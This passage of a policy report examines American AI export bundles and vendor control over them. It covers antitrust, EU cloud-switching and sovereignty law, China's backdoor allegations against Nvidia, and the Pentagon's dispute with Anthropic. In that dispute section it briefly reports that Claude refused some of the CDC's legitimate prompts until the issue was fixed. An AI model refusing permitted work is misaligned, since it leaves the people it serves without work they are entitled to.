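Exporters who work together can get further protection. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 partly exempts associations formed only to export goods from antitrust law. Another part of the 1982 legislation lets the Commerce Department, with the Justice Department's agreement, issue a certificate that shields specified export activities from criminal charges and triple damages. The consortia in the American AI Exports Program could apply for one if their plans did not substantially reduce competition within the United States. A certificate has no force in other countries.

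### When a government requires the bundle

A vendor has a stronger defense if the US government has ordered the bundle. American courts generally do not apply antitrust law to conduct that another federal law plainly requires, so a vendor could rely on an export license that allowed it to ship chips only to a data center it ran itself.

Government encouragement gives a vendor much less protection. In a 1940 price-fixing case, oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known of their plan and approved it. The Court said that this approval did not protect them, because Congress had not given those officials the power to grant immunity. The faster license reviews and help with financing that the export program offers are also only encouragement, so a vendor that ties its products to get them has still made its own choice.

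Foreign authorities may not accept even an American order as a complete defense. EU courts excuse a company's conduct if a law left it no real choice, but they developed this rule mainly for the laws of EU member states. An authority might decide that the American order required only part of what the vendor did. For example, a license condition about monitoring tenants would not require a ban on other companies' models. A court can also give priority to local law, as the Delhi High Court did when it ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to serve Nayara.

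### Who could act, and who already has

Many of the countries that might buy AI bundles have their own competition laws and have used them against American technology companies. India fined Google in 2022 over the terms it set for phone makers to get Android, including a requirement to install Google's apps. Indonesia's competition authority fined Google in January 2025 for making app developers use its payment system. Malaysia's law covers conduct abroad that affects competition in Malaysia. But a small country may hesitate to fine the only supplier of something it badly needs, so a major case is most likely to come from the EU.

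The EU's most relevant recent case concerned Microsoft, which had included its Teams meeting software in its office packages. In September 2025, the Commission accepted Microsoft's binding promise to sell the packages without Teams at a lower price and to make it easier for customers to move their Teams data to a rival. Customers can still buy the packages with Teams included. That November, the Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the stricter duties of its Digital Markets Act. In Britain, an inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that Microsoft's software licensing put rival clouds at a disadvantage, and recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft.

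The US Justice Department is reviewing Nvidia's purchase of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It has also been investigating Nvidia's wider practices for years, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026). *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the main question as whether Nvidia would gain control of a key distribution point for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* also mentions concerns about pressure on customers. This is the ongoing case closest to bundles, since a company that dominated chips and also ran the main model library could favor models that suited its chips.

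A separate inquiry concerns Nvidia's agreement with the chip company Groq, according to Stanciuc's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026). Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, and officials want to know whether it structured the deal this way to avoid an antitrust review. In November, Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, counted three Justice Department matters that could involve Nvidia, one of them antitrust. Criminal charges did not seem to be planned for now, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026). None of these inquiries has established that Nvidia unlawfully tied its products.

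When China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it forbade Nvidia to tie the two companies' products together in China and required it to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law. The announcement came during trade talks with Washington, so it may have had as much to do with the negotiations as with antitrust concerns. Still, the case shows how one government can restrict a vendor's sales while another requires them.

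### A right to leave

The EU also addresses lock-in directly through its Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025. The Act gives cloud customers a right to switch providers, without requiring proof that the current provider is dominant. A provider may demand no more than two months' notice, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can take its own data but not the vendor's trade secrets, so a hospital could leave with its scans and records but without the vendor's model. From January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, though they can still set penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

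The act covers cloud companies that serve customers in the EU, wherever the companies are based, so it would apply to a hosted service and, in most cases, to a vendor-run data center in Europe. It probably does not cover a sealed appliance used by a single customer, because the act defines a cloud service as involving a shared pool of computing resources. Services built mainly to one customer's requirements are exempt from some duties, including the ban on switching charges, so a vendor might avoid those duties by designing a national system to order.

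The act does not prevent a vendor from monitoring customers or closing an abuser's account, though providers must protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign government demands that conflict with European law. It mainly lowers the price a vendor can charge customers who stay. If 5 of the hospital's moving cost of 30 were the vendor's switching charges, the ban on those charges would cut the moving cost to 25 and the highest price the vendor could charge from 26 a year to 25. The remaining 25 in moving costs would still apply because the hospital would have to retrain its staff and test the new system before using it for patient care.

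## Will buyers accept vendor control, and what else can they buy?

Many companies already accept some vendor control by renting computing power from American cloud providers. Governments are more reluctant, especially for military and other sensitive work. Two governments have objected to a vendor's power over its product without showing that the vendor had that power. A buyer that refuses vendor control can download good open-weight models and find enough chips for a modest system, but equipping a large data center without American chips is much harder.

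### What buyers ask for

Governments that worry about foreign suppliers usually want local operation, their own encryption keys, the right to run offline, and protection against suspension from abroad. Local operation means a company subject to the buyer's laws runs the machines with local staff. Running offline lets a hospital or an army unit keep working if it loses its connection or has a dispute with the vendor. Protection against suspension is the hardest of these for a vendor to promise, because its home government can order it to stop serving a customer.

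Each of these demands takes away something the vendor needs to monitor the system or switch it off, so a vendor can't meet them all and keep full control.

US inspections are another source of resentment. In March 2026, the Trump administration withdrew a draft rule on chip exports that, according to leaks, would have required government approval for purchases of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that US officials could have used such a rule to inspect servers and operating logs in other countries, making foreign data centers a kind of American "enclave". A Chinese university might be expected to make this argument, but Saif Khan of IFP, a former Biden administration official, also worried that Washington wanted the global license requirements for leverage over allies rather than security.

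### Europe's proposed cloud law

European governments began to take these demands much more seriously in 2025, partly because of the dispute over the ICC prosecutor's email. That October, the European Commission invited bids for €180 million of cloud services and scored bidders on sovereignty.

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. Public bodies would assess the risks of the cloud services they use and buy services that meet one of four levels of assurance. The criteria cover how well a service is protected from foreign control, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Public buyers would have to consider open-source software first, which Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) calls a structural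 challenge to companies that sell proprietary software. The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years.

The act was still a proposal on November 18, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) was last updated. To become law, it needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Several European organizations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. A week before that update, members of the Parliament said the act should give Europe greater control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

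The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act may change less than its supporters hope. According to Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package*, the Commission says that only a fairly small share of public sector work may need the strictest level. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) expect the draft to preserve the status quo. One of their objections is that it treats dependence on foreign providers as a matter of information security. A service that is secure against hackers can still stop working if a foreign government orders the vendor to withdraw it.

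### India and Canada

India wants to run its own systems but doesn't insist on Indian chips. In his 2025 Independence Day speech, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for Indian operating systems, cybersecurity and AI. The government subsidizes access to about 38,000 AI chips, many made by Nvidia, in data centers that Indian companies run. A rule allowing only vendor-controlled exports would end this arrangement, and after Nayara's troubles with Microsoft and SAP, Indian officials would probably object strongly.

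Canada's worry is mostly legal. A government white paper on cloud computing concluded that Canada cannot have full sovereignty over its data while a company subject to another country's laws holds it. In September 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced plans for a Canadian "sovereign cloud". Canada is one of America's closest allies and an unlikely target for export controls, so its position suggests that vendor control can alienate buyers who have no interest in diverting chips.

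### How vendors have responded

American vendors have offered concessions to keep these customers. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep services running if it lost in court.

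Microsoft promised to fight a shutdown order but not to disobey one, so its promise only delays a shutdown and doesn't affect monitoring. The backup code could matter more, because it might let the partners restart services Microsoft had switched off. To restart a hosted AI model, they would also need its weights.

In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft executive in France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never give French data to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

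Some vendors go further and let a local company run the service. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud in France. Delos, a subsidiary of SAP, is meant to do the same for German public bodies, and the French defense company Thales controls a similar venture with Google. The local operator holds the customer records and the power to close accounts. The American company could degrade the service by withholding updates, but it could not remove an individual suspicious user without the operator's help.

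Amazon has given up less control. Its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has its own European management and staff living in the EU, but Amazon owns it. Amazon can therefore keep much of its ability to check customers and enforce its terms, although a European subsidiary might resist a US government order.

Microsoft and Google also sell disconnected systems.

| Vendor's concession | Effect on monitoring | Effect on remote disablement |
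|---|---|---|
| Contesting suspension orders in court | None | Delays a shutdown that a government has ordered |
| Letting the customer hold the encryption keys | Hides stored files, but leaves billing and usage records | None, since the vendor can still stop the service |
| Letting a local partner run the cloud | The partner sees the customers and decides what to report | The vendor can withhold updates, but the partner controls accounts |
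| Supplying a disconnected system | Ends it, except during visits | Leaves only expiring licenses and the withdrawal of support |

Under the US export program, the Commerce Department can let a foreign "national champion" be the lead supplier of a package's hardware or AI model in its home country, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi. The French developer Mistral, for example, could supply the model in a package for France. This would make the package easier to sell there, but the American suppliers would lose control of the model, the layer that reveals most about how people use a system.

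### China questions Nvidia about the H20

In July 2025, the US government let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain the chip's alleged "vulnerabilities and backdoors".

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's notice, which gives two reasons for suspicion. American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had reportedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. The notice cites China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that Nvidia had to submit supporting documents.

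The notice presents no evidence that the H20 contained a back door. The next day, Qian (2025) reported in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* that Nvidia had denied its products had back doors allowing remote access or control. Nvidia published its case against kill switches soon afterward.

Chinese authorities discouraged purchases anyway. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on August 12 that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies, warning especially strongly against using the H20 for government or national security work. The chip had brought in about 80 percent of Nvidia's revenue in China, according to 德正 (2025), writing for the German broadcaster DW. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the US restriction took full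 effect, and about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

Fear of a kill switch explains only part of this collapse. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and the US ban that spring had shown them that American supplies could stop at any time. In July, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which reportedly offended Chinese leaders. Still, the notice shows that American proposals for control can damage a vendor's goodwill, and perhaps its sales, before anyone has built the control into a chip.

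### The Pentagon objects to Anthropic's limits

The US government has also objected to an American vendor's power over its product. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In fall 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

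On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. He threatened otherwise to designate it a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

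An internal memo defended the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behavior during military operations. But the court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. Once the government had deployed a model on its own systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A safeguard scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the two bans, which were promises in a contract.

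So the Pentagon already had nearly everything that buyers concerned about sovereignty ask for, and it still objected to the vendor's remaining limits. It had some reason for concern. By its account, Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception, which would work poorly during a battle. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, also found that the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

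The courts have disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. On August 27, the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation made under a different law. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the worry about a kill switch and focused on the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer stressed trust and the prospect of "new red lines".

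Katsas's majority opinion held that a vendor can be a supply chain risk without hostile intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, quotes the opinion as saying that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA objects that this could penalize vendors for openly negotiated license terms. Judge Karen Henderson similarly warned in dissent that any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considered unreasonable would count as a risk.

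On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The majority's reading is awkward for American exporters. A foreign defense ministry applying the same definition could easily conclude that a vendor-controlled bundle is a supply chain risk, because the arrangement exists to let the vendor restrict or withdraw the bundle.

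Competition also weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors that would never claim a veto, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Foreign buyers could play vendors off in the same way, especially with 33 approved packages to choose from. If the US government wants vendors to keep control, it will probably have to set a minimum level that applies to all of them.

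### Chinese systems and Huawei's chips

A buyer that rejects every American offer can turn to China. Since early 2025, dozens of Chinese companies have sold all-in-one machines that combine servers, software and an open-weight model, often one of DeepSeek's. The buyer can run the machine offline and keep its data on the premises. But the buyer still depends on a foreign supplier for repairs and new software, and the Chinese government, like the US government, can give orders to its country's companies.

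These machines don't need many chips. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A server with eight of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, at 64 gigabytes per chip, has 512 gigabytes of memory:

671 ÷ 512 ≈ 1.3

The buyer therefore needs two servers, or 16 chips, to run the model for a modest number of users. A ministry could use a cluster this small to analyze intercepted messages without a vendor seeing.

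But Huawei can't make enough chips for a national data center. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

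Export buyers also have to compete with Chinese customers for those chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each is rated at roughly 12,000 TPP. The US-UAE framework would allow the Emirates up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, and if these were B200s, Huawei's entire planned output of 910Cs would provide this fraction of their computing power:

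(600,000 × 12,000) ÷ (500,000 × 36,000) = 0.4

A low price would not help buyers much if Huawei had no chips to deliver. In mid-2025, it was reportedly offering customers in the Gulf and Thailand only a few thousand of its older 910B chips.

Buyers also face pressure from Washington. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably developed or made them with American technology. That month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's AI hardware, but her office withdrew the remarks about a day later.

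### Open models and older chips

A buyer can run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips that it bought outright instead of choosing a complete Chinese system, and US rules still allow this in most of Europe. GPPi says that several recent Chinese models compete near the technological frontier and are cheaper to deploy. The best open models are some months behind the best American ones. The gap hardly matters to a city government that wants to translate letters, but it matters more to a security team defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest models.

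Older chips are useful too. A server with eight H200s has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, more than enough to hold R1. If American vendors stopped selling chips outright, the millions already sold would keep running models like this for years. The only locks on those chips would be the ones their makers had already built in.

With these alternatives available, vendor control is strongest when a buyer needs either the best model or a very large number of chips. Most attempts to train a leading model from scratch need at least one of these, but an abusive police force or a small military unit is much less likely to need either for what it might want to do with a finished model.

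### Bargaining while the lead lasts

A vendor can demand more control when its product is much better than the alternatives. Suppose an American bundle is worth 100 a year to a buyer and the best independent system is worth 80. If the vendor cut the buyer off, the disruption would cost 400. Ignoring other costs, the buyer should accept the bundle as long as the yearly chance of a cut-off is below:

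(100 − 80) ÷ 400 = 5 percent

If the independent system improves to 95, the limit falls to (100 − 95) ÷ 400, or about 1 percent. The buyer then has to be very confident that neither the vendor nor its government will ever use the switch.

The vendor's behavior also affects how buyers judge the risk. When Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026, foreign customers learned that they could lose service without having done anything wrong. Even a justified cut-off may leave other customers with the same worry if they can't see the evidence behind it.

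GPPi expects any US administration to use access to advanced technology as a "carrot and stick" while the American lead lasts, perhaps by requiring buyers to take the whole American stack to get the restricted parts. But each such demand gives buyers another reason to pay for alternatives, as India did when it built its own supercomputers. Chatham House advises like-minded countries to diversify their infrastructure for this reason, and argues that an AI system is harder to corrupt or bring down when no single actor controls every layer.

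Fudan University argues that completely cutting off chip sales could speed up the development of foreign substitutes, while limited sales could keep competitors dependent for longer. By the same reasoning, a hosted service might delay substitution better than a ban, because customers who can rent good chips have less need to develop their own.

The vendor's advantage will not disappear quickly, though. Even if the EU meets its target, tripling its data center capacity will take years, and many of the new data centers will probably use Nvidia chips. GPPi concedes that Europe cannot realistically free itself from all its dependencies. An exporter could reasonably use those years to establish modest controls that buyers might still tolerate later, such as location checks and clear rules for suspension. Imposing the most intrusive terms that buyers will accept today would be riskier.

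Vendors could also reduce the buyer's loss from a cut-off. If the buyer in the example kept a simple backup system that cut its loss from 400 to 100, it could accept a 20 percent yearly chance of a cut-off, or less after counting the cost of the backup. Helping a hospital keep an open model in reserve would reduce the vendor's power over the hospital, but it would also give the hospital less reason to refuse the bundle.

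### Most cloud customers stay with American companies

Buyers resist vendor control less than talk of sovereignty can suggest. The market tracker Synergy Research Group estimated in July 2025 that European customers' cloud spending had grown sixfold between 2017 and 2024, to €61 billion. European providers roughly tripled their revenue, but their share of the European market fell from 29 percent to 15 percent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 percent.

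The political disputes of 2025 did not stop this growth. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about $107 billion in the third quarter, 28 percent more than a year earlier, and the same three companies received more than 60 percent of it. Their customers were already using machines that an American company owned and could switch off. Supporters of vendor control can fairly argue that most buyers care more about price, quality and convenience than about who controls the machines, whatever their governments say.

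The market figures are weaker evidence that buyers would accept close monitoring. Customers who rent under the usual privacy promises have not agreed to the supervision that a vendor-controlled bundle would need. Some customers also stay because moving is expensive. And the totals mostly reflect the choices of private companies, while a bundle for a country would need approval from a government that has to think about wars and sanctions.

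Today's customers rent knowing that they could buy chips instead. The modest version of vendor control would leave them that choice, and the market figures suggest that many would keep renting. Under the strong version they could only rent, and we can't infer how they would respond from a market where buyers can still own their machines.
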